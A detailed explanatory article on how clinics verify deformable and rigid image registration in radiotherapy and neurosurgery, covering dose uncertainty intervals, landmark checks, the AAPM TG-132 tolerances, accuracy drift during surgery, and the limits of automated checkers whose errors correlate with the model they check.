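Hémon and colleagues tested their dose uncertainty estimates on the same nine cervical cancer patients, who came from four French centres and had 25 sessions each. They used stored scans to simulate a new plan for each day's anatomy. They used the spread of the ensemble's doses to calculate an interval of three standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the errors were normally distributed and the uncertainty was the right size, 99.7% of true values would fall inside this interval.

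The ranking test compared the ensemble's disagreement around each organ with the distance between the warped outline and a clinician-approved one. The calibration test measured how much of a reference dose curve lay inside the interval.

| Organ | Correlation of uncertainty with outline error | Share of reference curve inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | 0.63 | 96% |
| Bladder | 0.66 | 85% |
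| Rectum | Below 0.3 | 76% |

For the rectum, the estimate neither ranked the errors well nor gave their size correctly. If the errors were normally distributed, 76% coverage would mean the stated standard deviation was about 2.5 times too small. Hémon and colleagues point to the rectum's changing shape, poorly visible edges and gas.

Adding the squares of the daily uncertainties to combine the sessions may also have made the intervals too narrow, because it treats each day's error as independent. With 25 equal sessions, this shrinks the relative uncertainty of the total to a fifth of a single day's. But the errors do not average out if the registration misplaces the rectal wall in the same direction every day.

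The reference curves were not fully independent either. They came from virtual CTs made by deforming the planning CT to each day's CBCT, so one registration error could affect both the estimate and the reference. Hémon and colleagues therefore describe the coverage as relative consistency, and add that their ensemble was too small to validate the intervals.

Even so, the intervals could change a clinical decision. One goal was that less than 80% of the bladder should receive 30 Gy or more. Suppose the mean estimate is 76%, with an interval from 70% to 82%. A team that saw only the mean would continue, but the interval would alert it that a plausible registration breaks the limit. The team could then review the plan, optimise it again or monitor the patient more closely. For the target, it would look at the lower end of the interval, because the goal was for at least 95% of the volume to receive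 42.75 Gy. Hémon and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit in several sessions is a more reliable reason to adapt than crossing it once. The study was retrospective, so it did not test whether using the intervals this way helps patients.

The result also depends on how a clinic models the uncertainty. In an example from *A practical probabilistic framework for deformable image registration uncertainty in radiotherapy* (2026), assuming the same registration uncertainty everywhere gave much wider dose intervals than letting it vary with distance. Wider intervals would make more plans appear to risk breaking a dose limit. *Adaptive Radiotherapy in the Era of Image Guidance and Artificial Intelligence* advises against treating accumulated dose as an exact measurement, and calls for stronger evidence when teams use it for immediate decisions than when they use it to review a treatment afterwards.

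### Use in clinics

The need for uncertainty estimates is perhaps clearest in reirradiation, where a patient receives radiotherapy near tissue irradiated in an earlier course. *Robust organ mapped dose* uses several registrations to show the uncertainty in the earlier dose, because subtle failures of deformable registration are hard to detect and there is no true mapping to compare with. In *Individualised dose mapping uncertainty estimation in the reirradiation setting*, six registrations gave dose uncertainty maps comparable to those from 16, in less than half the computing time.

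Clinics have so far relied mainly on checks other than uncertainty estimates, which *Robust organ mapped dose* lists as visual assessment, basic similarity scores, landmarks and comparisons of outlines. *Clinical workflow for reirradiation*, a national consensus, classes inspecting the blended images and the deformation by eye as a "must", but quantitative measures, such as one that reveals folded tissue, only as a "should".

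Hémon and colleagues released their method as a free add-on for 3D Slicer, an open-source program for medical images, where users can display the uncertainty map and export the dose. They describe building such tools into commercial treatment planning systems as future work.

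## Checking a registration at known landmarks

The simplest check in clinical use takes seconds and needs no uncertainty estimate. During surgery, the surgeon touches a landmark, such as the nasion (the dip at the top of the nose), with the tip of a tracked pointer and looks at the screen. If the screen shows the tip 4 mm inside the skull, the registration is off by roughly 4 mm at that point.

Radiotherapy physicists do the same with two scans. In *Evaluation of Deformable Image Registration Methods for Dose Monitoring*, an oncologist marked 14 points on each patient's planning CT, including the forks of the carotid arteries and the notch in the thyroid cartilage. The oncologist then marked the same points on six weekly CTs taken during treatment. The landmark error is

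TRE = |T(p) − q|

where p is a landmark's position in the first scan, T is the registration and q is where the expert found the same landmark in the second scan.

The check uses only the program's output, so it works equally well on a classical search and on a learned model. It also estimates the error that matters to the patient, in millimetres, but only at the chosen points and at the time of the check.

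### Keeping the points out of the registration

A point used to compute the registration is a poor check on it, because the fit has already pulled that point towards its counterpart. In the earlier example with four fiducials and a typical localization error of 2 mm, the expected gap at those fiducials was 1.4 mm. Suppose the surgeon also touches a fifth point, near the centre of the four, that the software did not use in the fit. The expected registration error there is 1.0 mm, but the surgeon locates the point with an error of about 2 mm, so the expected gap is √(1.0² + 2.0²), or 2.2 mm.

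The unused fifth point therefore shows a larger error than the displayed fiducial registration error when nothing is wrong, but it can reveal a shift that the displayed error misses. If the reference frame slips by 6 mm after registration, the reading at the fifth point rises to about 6.4 mm, while the displayed error does not change.

*Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* describes a system that registered the patient automatically from a CT taken in the operating room. The surgeons tested the registration by placing a pointer on artificial landmarks that the registration had not used. They could also project outlines of those landmarks into the microscope view and see whether the outlines lined up with the landmarks.

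With deformable registration, it is easier to accidentally check the result at the same landmarks that were used to produce it. *Review and recommendations on deformable image registration uncertainties for radiotherapy applications* (Nenoff, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) describes how some programs take landmarks or organ outlines as input along with the images. *Rigid and Deformable Image Registration for Radiation Therapy* (Rong, Rosu-Bubulac and colleagues, 2021), a guide for hospitals joining trials run by the research group NRG Oncology, encourages users to correct a registration by hand at matching landmarks where the software allows it. That is sensible, but the team then needs different landmarks to check the result.

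*Tools and recommendations for commissioning and quality assurance of deformable image registration* recommends checking a registration at points that people have marked by hand, because developers can design the registration program to optimise any automatic measure.

### The recommendations of Task Group 132

The standard guidance for radiotherapy is *Use of image registration and fusion algorithms and techniques in radiotherapy* (2017), the report of Task Group 132 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). The group reasoned that planning or delivery always uses a registration's output, so the person doing that next step needs to know how accurate the output is.

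Commissioning establishes whether a program is accurate enough to use, while verification establishes whether an individual patient's registration is acceptable. The table follows the *MIRSIG position paper* (Lowther, Louwe and colleagues, 2022), which adapted the task group's criteria for Australia and New Zealand.

| | Commissioning the software | Verifying one patient's registration |
|---|---|---|
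| When | Before clinical use, every year and after an upgrade | Before anyone uses the registration |
| Images | Phantoms (physical or digital test objects) and example clinical scans | The patient's own scans |
| Main criteria | Landmark error within the largest voxel dimension, about 2–3 mm; Dice of about 0.80–0.90; no folded tissue | Right scans and orientation; transferred outlines within 1–2 voxels of visible anatomy; remaining mismatch in line with the safety margin |
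| Is the true mapping known? | Yes, for digital phantoms | No |

According to *Variability in commercially available deformable image registration*, the task group wants 95% of voxels in one of its digital phantoms to be within 2 mm of the truth and none to be off by 5 mm or more.

Staff check individual patients' registrations mainly by eye. They overlay the two scans, or show them as alternating squares of a checkerboard, and look for edges that don't meet. Lowther and colleagues think an overlay is probably enough when matching a CBCT to the planning CT, but they would use most of the quantitative tools before anyone relied on an accumulated dose.

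One reason to use landmarks mainly at commissioning is the time they take. Marking 100 pairs by hand takes 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Tools and recommendations*, while the editing and planning steps of an Ethos session typically take 15 to 30 minutes. At the same marking rate, five pairs would take two or three minutes.

The task group also wants a written record for each patient. On a request form, the doctor specifies the scans, the purpose of the registration and the region that matters most. Whoever performs the registration then reports an accuracy level. *Improving patient specific quality assurance for image registration* (Yuen, Poder and colleagues, 2025) implements a version of this system in which level 0 means that the whole scan is aligned and level 1 that the region of interest is. Level 3 allows use for diagnosis only. At level 4, the doctor has to view the scans side by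 side without merging them.

Yuen and colleagues used this system in one Australian department for a year, making more than 100 checks of PET scans registered to planning CTs, and listed its weak points. One was matching the ninth thoracic vertebra to the tenth. Another was that the oncologist could miss the report, assume level 1 when the registration was only level 3, and outline the tumour in the wrong place. The department added a second review by a physicist, after the oncologist draws the target and before planning starts. Yuen and colleagues don't report how many errors either review caught, so their paper is better evidence of where the process can fail than of how well it works.

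More recent guidance supplements the 2017 report. Barry, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Australian Society of Medical Imaging and Radiation Therapy Image Registration*, repeat that staff should document the accuracy of every registration. They ask radiation therapists for at least a visual assessment, and for measurements where appropriate, for example when a treatment delivers a large dose in very few sessions. They want the same checks in adaptive radiotherapy, whatever the time pressure. They also warn that correcting a transferred outline by hand leaves the underlying registration unchanged, so staff should not reuse it for another purpose, such as adding up doses.

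### Whether the software meets the tolerances

Latifi, Caudell and colleagues (2018), in *Practical quantification of image registration accuracy following the AAPM TG‐132 report framework*, applied the tests from AAPM Task Group 132 to a commercial program, Mirada. They used seven pairs of chest CTs, each showing a patient after breathing in and after breathing out, with 100 or 300 landmarks per pair. The mean error ranged from 3.4 to 8.9 mm, against the task group's limit of 2 mm, and the maximum error ranged from 10.1 to 29.0 mm, against a limit of 5 mm. In the patient with the 29 mm error, the lung outlines overlapped with a Dice score of 0.98 or 0.99, so the registration would have passed a check of the outlines alone.

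Rong and colleagues had nine institutions test four commercial programs and concluded that the 2–3 mm tolerance "can hardly be met" when the software registers entire chest scans. The programs had few problems with points that moved less than 10 mm between breaths. Errors grew with movement, although the median error for two programs stayed below 5 mm even for points that moved up to 25 mm. These tests are demanding because a full breath deforms the chest more than most changes between treatment sessions do.

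Average errors also hide local failures. Nenoff and colleagues cite a study in which 35 institutions ran three commercial programs on artificial head and neck scans with known deformations. Every program had a mean error below 3 mm, yet the largest errors exceeded 2 cm.

A fixed tolerance is crude because the same registration error matters more where the dose falls steeply. Nenoff and colleagues argue that tolerances should be based on clinical need rather than on what registration programs can achieve.

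### What a few points can show

Suppose a deformable registration has failed in a fraction p of an organ, and a physicist checks n points chosen at random. Each point misses the failure with probability 1 − p. All of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one hits it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The last column of the table gives the largest failure that all n checks would still miss one time in twenty.

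| Points checked | Chance of hitting a failure in 10% of the organ | Chance of hitting a failure in 1% | Failure that escapes 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 95% of the organ |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 45% |
| 14 | 77% | 13% | 19% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 3% |

A liver has a volume of about 1.5 litres, so 1% of it would fill a ball 3 cm across, which is as big as many tumours. Low errors at five landmarks are therefore weak evidence that the registration is accurate at a particular tumour, unless one of the landmarks is close to it. Any spot check has the same limit, including an audit of a random sample of another AI system's outputs.

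The formula also assumes that the points are independent. Five forks along one blood vessel may all lie in the same well-registered patch, and the physicist would then learn little more from all five than from one.

Rigid registration can be checked with far fewer landmarks, because six numbers determine the error everywhere. Three well-spaced landmarks that are not in a line are enough to reveal a wrong shift or rotation anywhere in the head. One landmark is not enough, because a rotation error about an axis through the nasion leaves the nasion aligned, while the back of the head can be off by several millimetres.

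An off-by-one vertebra error affects every point, so checking a single landmark can reveal it, as long as that landmark doesn't repeat from one vertebra to the next.

### The error in the landmark itself

People place landmarks imprecisely. In the head and neck study with 14 landmarks, two experts' marks for the same point were 2.01 mm apart on average, according to Nenoff and colleagues. The best registration methods differed from the first expert's marks by 2.44 mm, so much of the software's apparent error could have come from imprecise marking.

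Marking error limits how strict a tolerance can be. If the registration were perfect and the landmark readings contained only a marking error, typically 2 mm and equally likely in every direction, about 8% of readings would still exceed 3 mm. With five landmarks, the chance that at least one did would be 34%. Adding landmarks improves coverage but also produces more false alarms if the team reacts to every reading above the limit. It is more reasonable to mark a suspicious point again, or look at its neighbours, before rejecting the registration.

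Averaging the marks of several observers can reduce marking error. Hoffmann, Krause and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy quantification of a deformable image registration tool*, built their reference from 30 to 50 landmarks per patient, marked by multiple experts, in 16 patients. This much marking suits commissioning, but no clinic could do it at every session.

Software can also find the landmarks. *Geometric and dosimetric accuracy of deformable image registration between average‐intensity images* used a program that found about 600 matching points in each pair of lung scans. In ten patients, the average error at these points was 2.5 mm, compared with 2.4 mm at 16 points marked by hand. This makes dense checks practical, but a program that matches points by their appearance may fail on the same features as the registration program.

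### Landmarks lie where registration is easiest

The coverage formula overestimates coverage in practice because people don't choose landmarks at random. They choose points they can recognise in both images, which means edges, corners and forks with good contrast. *Evaluating positional accuracy using megavoltage cone-beam computed tomography for IMRT* used four bony landmarks to check the positions of head and neck patients, and matched the edges of the bones because edges are easier to see than centres. In the study with 14 landmarks, only two were inside the parotid glands, which are salivary glands that clinicians often try to spare during radiotherapy. Most of the others were on bone, cartilage, arteries or the surfaces of the mouth and throat.

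Rong and colleagues point out that good accuracy at landmarks doesn't guarantee good accuracy elsewhere, even nearby, because the image contrast that makes a landmark visible also helps the registration program align the images there. Training a network to match images likewise rewards aligning these visible features.

If each landmark has a chance r of falling inside the failed region, n landmarks detect the failure with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. r can be far smaller than p, the fraction of the organ that the failure fills. If the failure fills 10% of the organ but lies mostly in featureless tissue, so that r is only 1%, five landmarks detect it 5% of the time, rather than the 41% expected if r equaled p. If nobody can mark a point in the failed region, r is zero and more landmarks don't help.

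Registration programs also differ most in featureless tissue. Nenoff and colleagues describe a study that used several open-source programs to add up the dose over the breathing cycle for tumours in the lung and liver. In the lung, where vessels stand out against air, the choice of program usually changed the dose covering 95% of the tumour by less than 0.5 Gy, but the largest change was 7.85 Gy. In the liver, the largest change was 29 Gy.

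Physicists can partly fill this gap by testing whether the deformation is physically plausible. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the registration expands or shrinks each small piece of tissue. A value of 1 means no change in volume, 2 means a doubling, and a negative value usually means the mapping has folded the tissue over itself. *Tools and recommendations* reports measured ranges of 0.85 to 1.10 for the liver and 0.94 to 1.07 for the kidney. A value of 1.8 in the middle of a liver would therefore be suspicious, even with no landmarks there to check. But this test misses smooth errors, because sliding the whole region sideways by a centimetre leaves the determinant at 1.

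Clinics can also improve this check by choosing the landmarks in advance, which prevents staff from picking the ones that happen to fit. *Executive summary of AAPM Report Task Group 113* suggests that clinical trial designers consider specifying the landmarks for validating a registration. Where the anatomy allows, at least one landmark should be close to the target.

### How long a check lasts

Surgeons usually check accuracy just after registration, but they rely on the registration for hours. In *The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy*, Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues (2013) measured how accuracy changed over that time in 55 consecutive patients who had brain surgery between April and July 2011 with one of two navigation systems. The teams registered patients by scanning the skin surface with a laser, or by touching skin markers, anatomical landmarks or bone screws.

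The first check, at the nasion, gave a mean error of 2.9 mm. The standard deviation, 3.3 mm, was larger than the mean, so a few patients must have had much larger errors than the rest. Surface matching usually fits the face, where the nasion is, so the error may have been greater at the back of the head.

The teams then repeated the check at set stages, using one measurement point on the head clamp and another on the bone.

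| Step or time | Mean added error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching the surgical drapes | 2.7 mm | 1.7 mm |
| Attaching the skin retractors | 1.2 mm | 1.0 mm |
| Opening the skull | 1.0 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Installing a ring for holding instruments | 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| After 30 minutes of surgery, overall | 1.3 mm | 1.5 mm |
| After 5.5 hours of surgery, overall | 4.4 mm | 1.8 mm |

The rows don't add up to a running total, since the figure for draping alone is larger than the overall loss after 30 minutes. The study was retrospective and came from a single department, and long operations may differ from short ones in ways that affect accuracy. Still, the added error after 5.5 hours was larger than the average error at the start. If the added error grew steadily, its average would have passed 3 mm just over three hours into surgery.

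If the head, the frame or the tissue moves after registration, the screen may not show it, because the software keeps using the old registration. A landmark check is therefore evidence only about the time when the surgeon made it, and it is out of date after anything that could have moved them. Draping, which comes soon after the first check, can make that check out of date before the first incision.

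It makes sense to repeat the check after each such step and again before any critical one, such as cutting near an artery. The drapes may cover the nasion, so the surgeon needs landmarks that are within reach. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* describes drilling small holes in the bone around the planned opening and recording their positions early on. The surgeon can later touch the holes to test the registration and use them to restore it if it has drifted. They cannot correct movement that happened before the surgeon recorded them. After using the holes to restore the registration, the surgeon needs a different point for the next check.

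The landmark's position helps to locate the fault. If the frame is attached to the head clamp, a point on the clamp shows whether the frame has moved, but only a point on the skull shows whether the head has slipped inside the clamp.

More recent figures for navigation accuracy are similar to the starting error in 2011. *Precision in Neuronavigation Systems*, a review of 51 studies published up to January 2023, found a pooled error of 2.34 mm for optical tracking and 2.09 mm for systems with augmented reality. The review calls the optical figure a target registration error in one place and a fiducial registration error in another. This ambiguity is serious because the two errors can be unrelated in a given patient. Mean target errors in individual studies of optical systems ranged from 0.7 to 6.1 mm. A pooled mean also doesn't show how long after registration each team measured the error,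 so it cannot show whether the loss of accuracy during surgery has shrunk.

Newer registration methods improve the initial registration, but they don't stop the reference frame from moving later. When the patient lies face down or with the head turned, the camera may not see the face properly, and gravity shifts the skin that surface matching depends on. *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching* describes a method that avoids both problems by using a CBCT taken with the patient already in position for surgery. The same paper notes that marking the edge of a bone flap tolerates larger errors, while a biopsy or drilling at the base of the skull needs accuracy better than a millimetre.

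### Brain shift and removed tissue

Once the surgeon opens the skull and the membrane beneath it, fluid drains and the brain sags, which is called brain shift. A check on bone can then pass, with the pointer landing exactly on a drilled hole in the skull, even though the tumour below is no longer where the scan shows it. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* treats brain shift as unavoidable and recommends landmarks on the brain itself, such as prominent surface vessels. The surgeon can compare a vessel's outline in the microscope view with the real vessel and slide the image until they match. This corrects the position across the field of view but not in depth, and tissue several centimetres down may move differently from the surface.

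Registration is harder to check where tissue has been removed, because that tissue no longer has a true position to measure against and the landmark may have been removed with it. The same problem arises in radiotherapy when a tumour shrinks between sessions. *Tools and recommendations* concludes that no ground truth exists in such cases. Landmarks therefore cannot test that part of the mapping, however many remain elsewhere.

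Repeat imaging can restore a reference after the anatomy has changed. A CT, MRI or ultrasound taken during the operation shows the current anatomy, without the tissue the surgeon has removed, and the surgeon can navigate directly on the new images. In the epilepsy operations, the team could use tracked ultrasound to verify the navigation before removing any tissue. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the second CBCT serves a similar purpose.

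If the team still wants to overlay the original plan or a preoperative MRI on the new images, software again has to register the old anatomy to the new, where part of it is missing. Navigating on the new scan alone avoids this, but the surgeon loses any information that only the earlier scan contained. The new scan also starts to go out of date when the operation resumes, so the surgeon has to repeat the landmark check on it too.

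## Checking a registration with a second algorithm

A landmark check takes staff time at every session. A second algorithm can check every registration, and staff need to review only the ones it flags. But the second algorithm helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose a registration program is wrong in a share e of cases, and the checker misses a share m of those. The share of undetected errors is then e × m. The value of m has to come from cases that the program gets wrong. A checker that is right 99% of the time overall is worthless if the other 1% are exactly the cases where the registration fails. A check is independent if it is no more likely to fail on those cases than on any others. Full independence is probably rare, but engineers can make a checker differ from the program in several ways:

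- **Data:** it can learn from different patients, so that the same unusual anatomy is less likely to defeat both.
- **Inputs:** it can use information that the registration ignored, such as how far the couch moved.
- **Method:** it can apply a fixed anatomical rule, for example, to a neural network's output.
- **Training target:** it can learn to recognise misaligned images, whereas a registration network learns to make images match.

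Recomputing a similarity score provides little independent evidence that a registration is correct. Most registration tools on treatment machines already rely on such scores, as Neylon, Luximon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proof‐of‐concept study of artificial intelligence‐assisted review of CBCT image guidance*.

### A rule about the spacing of vertebrae

One of the simplest checks measures the spacing between neighbouring vertebrae. Netherton, Rhee and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a multiview architecture for automatic vertebral labeling*, trained a network to find and name each vertebra on a planning CT. Their software then calculates how much the spacing changes from one pair of vertebrae to the next. If three successive gaps are 30, 31 and 60 mm, the changes are 1 and 29 mm. The software flags the scan because 29 mm is far above the limit of about 10 mm that the researchers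 chose during development. They used changes in spacing rather than the spacing itself because normal spacing varies along the spine, and implants or collapsed vertebrae can alter it.

The rule works well when the network skips a vertebra. Most people have five lumbar vertebrae, and the network left a gap in its labels when a patient had six. In the test set, the rule flagged all five patients with an extra vertebra, but it missed one patient who had only four.

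Among 94 test patients, the best version of the network mislabelled six, and the rule caught four of them (67% sensitivity), with a specificity of 95%. One of the two misses was a scan of the middle of the spine in which every label was off by one. All the gaps were normal, so the rule did not flag it. The rule uses a different method from the network, but its only input is the positions that the network produced, which look the same whether the labels are right or shifted by one. Netherton and colleagues suggest pairing algorithms that fail independently.

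### A network trained to recognise misalignment

To find an error that shifts everything together, the checker needs the images themselves. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Virginia Commonwealth University built a detector that compares the planning CT with the CBCT. *Development and interinstitutional validation of an automatic vertebral‐body misalignment error detector* introduced the part that handles vertebrae. The full system, which Luximon and colleagues used to search past treatments, works as follows:

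1. The software loads both scans in the alignment that staff used for treatment.
2. One network classifies the CBCT as head and neck, chest and abdomen, or pelvis.
3. The software takes three slices at right angles from each scan. They pass through a point in the spine or, for the pelvis, through the centre of the treatment.
4. A separate network for that body region compares the slices and outputs a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that misalignment is most likely.
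5. The software flags the session if the score is above a threshold, or if it is moderately high and far above the scores of the patient's neighbouring sessions.

Real misalignments are too rare to train on, so the team made its own. It treated the clinics' registrations as correct examples. For the chest and abdomen, people moved the scan up or down by one vertebra and then aligned it as well as they could, with realistic rotations. For the other two regions, the team shifted the scans by 10 mm in random directions. The dataset had 6,376 image pairs from 680 patients.

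The detector has a different training target from a registration program, but it uses the same two scans. Neylon and colleagues also caution that it favours high-contrast features such as bone and the edges of air pockets. Registration programs also align best on these features, so the detector may be weakest in the soft tissue where a registration is hardest to verify.

### The pilot

Neylon and colleagues built a version that runs every night and lists the previous day's most suspicious alignments. They tested it on 1,357 registrations from 197 patients. Three physicists reviewed 100 cases, each from a different patient. Half had the highest scores, and half were chosen at random from the rest. The physicists rated each case from 1, a perfect match, to 4, a deviation serious enough to stop treatment until someone had investigated.

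A threshold of 0.87 flagged every case with an average rating above 2, for a sensitivity of 100%. The specificity was 82% after an adjustment for the large share of high-scoring cases in the sample. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same 100 cases. The pilot found no gross misalignments, so the 100% sensitivity measures agreement with physicists about which alignments need a closer look, not whether the detector would catch an alignment to the wrong vertebra.

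Some of these cases still mattered. One patient's chest tumour shrank so much over five sessions that the windpipe moved into the treatment field, and the score rose as this happened. In another patient, gas in the bowel hid the lymph nodes the team was trying to treat. The score was only 0.00002, far below the threshold, but it stood out from the scores at the patient's earlier sessions, so watching for jumps can catch a change like this.

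### Seven errors among 1,362 flags

Luximon and colleagues ran the detector on 17,612 registrations from 2,414 patients. It flagged 1,362 of them (7.7%), 896 for exceeding a threshold and 466 as jumps. Physicists reviewed the flagged cases and found the seven off-by-one vertebra errors described earlier, which occurred in 0.04% of sessions.

Only one flag in 195 was a real error, mainly because errors are rare. The table assumes 10,000 sessions with four errors, and a detector that catches all four.

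| Specificity | False alarms | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 92.3% (about the rate in the search) | 770 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 29% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 80% |

Even at 99.9% specificity, most flags would be false. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more errors.

The detector also raised more false alarms in the search than in testing. On the chest and abdomen test set, 1.2% of correct alignments exceeded the threshold, but 6.6% of chest and abdominal sessions did in the search. Across all regions, the false alarms included scans with image artifacts and scans of arms and legs, which the training data lacked. Others showed shielding that staff had placed on the patient for treatment but not for the planning scan.

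The detector was still an efficient way to search old records. At three minutes per case, reviewing the flagged sessions would take about 68 hours, or about ten hours for each error found. Reviewing every session would take 880 hours.

### Review afterwards or an alarm during the session

The same flag rate would be hard to tolerate while a patient is on the table. On a machine that treats 30 patients a day, staff would see two or three alarms a day but a real error only about once every four months. After a hundred or more false alarms, they would probably dismiss the real one too. Each alarm would also prolong the session, giving the patient more time to move. A physicist who reviews the flags the next morning can take more time and compare each session with the ones around it.

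By then, the patient has received the dose. Later review is most useful in a long course of treatment, where the team can prevent a repeat and perhaps make up the missing dose. One stomach patient was misaligned in three of 21 sessions, so catching the first error the next day might have prevented the other two. The lung patient was due to receive a quarter of the total dose in the session that went wrong. For treatments like that, a check that raises an alarm before the beam starts could be worth using even if it gives many false alarms.

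Neylon and colleagues hope to build such an alarm, which would block the beam until the operator corrected the alignment or acknowledged the warning. Several people who worked on the detector have since launched a company, AcuityRT, to analyse CBCT scans for errors, according to ASTRO's *AIGRT*. They therefore have a financial interest in how well such tools perform.

### Why the error rate is a lower bound

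Luximon and colleagues describe 0.04% as an absolute error rate, with an uncertainty of 0.02 percentage points either way. That range accounts only for chance variation in a count of seven errors. The physicists reviewed only the flagged sessions, so the count leaves out any errors in the other 16,250.

The detector found all three errors that staff had reported, but this is weak evidence of high sensitivity. A detector that caught only 40% of errors would find three out of three about 6% of the time. Errors that staff noticed may also be easier to detect than ones they missed. If the detector caught half of all errors, the true error rate would be about 0.08%. The count also excludes shifts of less than about 1 cm, some of which could matter for a small target.

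### Simulated errors and real ones

The search also suggests that real errors can be harder to recognise than simulated ones. The chest and abdomen threshold caught 95% of simulated vertebra errors in testing, but the thresholds caught only five of the seven real errors in the search. The other two, both among the three that staff had reported, showed up only as jumps from neighbouring sessions. Seven errors in four patients are too few for a new estimate of sensitivity.

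Watching for jumps can't fully make up for this. It doesn't work for single-session treatments or in the first session of a longer course, when there are no earlier scores to compare against.

Unsupervised anomaly detection is an alternative that looks for unusual cases without needing labelled examples of errors. *Pilot Clinical Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision Support Tool*, by Luximon, Pijanowski and colleagues, describes the first prospective clinical use of such a system for reviewing CBCT-guided treatments. An unusual case isn't necessarily an error, so this approach may not reduce false alarms.

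Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Research on real-time detection of radiotherapy setup errors*, took a similar approach but used only the six numbers that describe each couch correction. This makes the inputs more independent, because the check doesn't use the images that led to the registration error. It might have helped in the ASTRO near miss, where nobody investigated an unusually large couch move. But the study had no confirmed mistakes to test against, so it counted a correction as abnormal if any of the six numbers was more than three standard deviations from the average. The model found 52% of these at a false alarm rate of about 5%. This shows that the model can find unusual numbers, but it is little evidence of whether the model would find misaligned patients.

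### When the model and its checker are wrong together

Two algorithms can agree because both are right or because they share an error. In *A prospectively deployed deep learning-enabled automated quality assurance tool*, Kehayias, Bontempi and colleagues (2025) tested a check for spine treatments aimed at the wrong vertebra. The check uses the organ-outlining network TotalSegmentator to label every vertebra on the CT, then calculates the dose to each one and emails staff about possible errors.

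Among 513 past patients, the tool caught one treatment at the wrong level and three near misses. During 15 months of clinical use, it flagged 49 of 520 cases. Six were documentation errors, and in the other 43 the patient had unusual anatomy that clinicians already knew about.

Kehayias and colleagues estimate a false negative rate of 0.03%, apparently by multiplying the network's 4% error rate by the frequency of reported spine treatment errors, which was four in 513 patients, or 0.8%. This is valid only if the network is no more likely to fail on the patients whom staff get wrong, but an extra vertebra could confuse both staff and the network. If the network mislabelled a quarter of the patients whom staff get wrong, the rate of missed errors would be 0.2%, more than six times the estimate. A hospital might also use the same network twice without realising it, because Hémon and colleagues'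 registration method compares images using TotalSegmentator's features.

A test of a spinal radiotherapy planning tool in Cape Town and London shows how a shared error can arise. *An Automated Treatment Planning Framework for Spinal Radiation Therapy* (Netherton, Nguyen and Cardenas, 2022) introduced the tool. It locates the vertebrae with two networks trained on different groups of patients, then outlines each vertebra twice, once from each network's positions. Another model then checks for signs of error, mainly differences between the two outlines.

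Netherton, Duprez and colleagues (*External validation of an algorithm to detect vertebral level mislabeling*, 2025) ran this tool on 81 patients at the two hospitals. In 11 of the 40 London patients, the networks misplaced points in the chest part of the spine. They added a correction that moved any point that was too far in front of the spinal canal back to a fixed limit, and applied it to both networks' results. The last row of the table is the share of unacceptable outlines multiplied by the share that the check missed.

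| | London, before | London, after | Cape Town, before | Cape Town, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrae correctly identified | 92% | 96% | 83% | 87% |
| Unacceptable outlines | 16% | 13% | 23% | 39% |
| Share of those that the check caught | 87% | 74% | 89% | 80% |
| Unacceptable outlines that it missed, as a share of all | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 7.8% |

In London, the correction reduced the number of bad outlines but increased the number that the check would have missed. Netherton and colleagues think the correction may have made the two sets of outlines more alike even where both were wrong, leaving less disagreement for the check to detect. In Cape Town, bad outlines became more common overall, so shared error explains only part of the increase in missed ones there. A hospital that improves a model therefore needs to test its checker again, especially if the same change affects both.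 The same concern applies when one language model judges another.

### Checks for flat X-rays

Most of the French vertebra errors occurred with flat X-rays, so 2D/3D registration particularly needs a good check. In the review by Unberath and colleagues, none of the four studies of verification examined the X-ray or the overlay itself. Two used the final matching score and the relative positions of several separately registered vertebrae. If one vertebra is at an odd angle to its neighbours, at least one of the registrations is probably wrong. But as with the spacing rule, this comparison could miss an error that moves all the vertebrae together.

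Another study trained a small network on how the matching score changed around the chosen position. The fourth study compared the result with known false matches, but this seems to require already knowing the right answer. Unberath and colleagues called the lack of robust, general methods "a regrettable omission".

Later work does use the images. Luximon and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Petragallo and others trained a network to detect vertebra misalignments in flat X-rays and tested it on data from several institutions. Luximon and colleagues report that their group's X-ray and CBCT detectors had a sensitivity above 85.5% at 95% specificity. Those tests used simulated errors, so they don't show how well the X-ray detector would find real ones.

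### Whether people still need to inspect every outline

Temple and Rowbottom (2024), in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, argue for moving toward using algorithms to check other algorithms, so that hospitals might no longer need someone to inspect every automatic outline. They used a commercial program to outline four organs in 500 head and neck patients and compared the results with outlines drawn by experts. They counted an outline as a gross failure if its Dice score was more than three standard deviations below the average from an earlier group of 50 patients.

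Of 2,000 outlines, 44 fell below the limit. In 20 of these, the human outline was wrong. The program failed on the other 24, or 1.2% of the total. Fifteen of these failures involved unusual anatomy, such as a metal plate that the program had included in the jaw. Four involved artifacts from dental work, three involved the patient's position, and two had no clear cause.

Temple and Rowbottom argue that people are bad at spotting errors they seldom see, so inspecting everything adds work without guaranteeing that anyone will catch the failures. They would prefer checks that focus on the riskier cases. A checker's flags would also be correct more often here than for vertebra errors, because failures are more common. With 95% sensitivity and specificity, about one flag in five would be correct at a failure rate of 1.2%, compared with about one in 130 at 0.04%.

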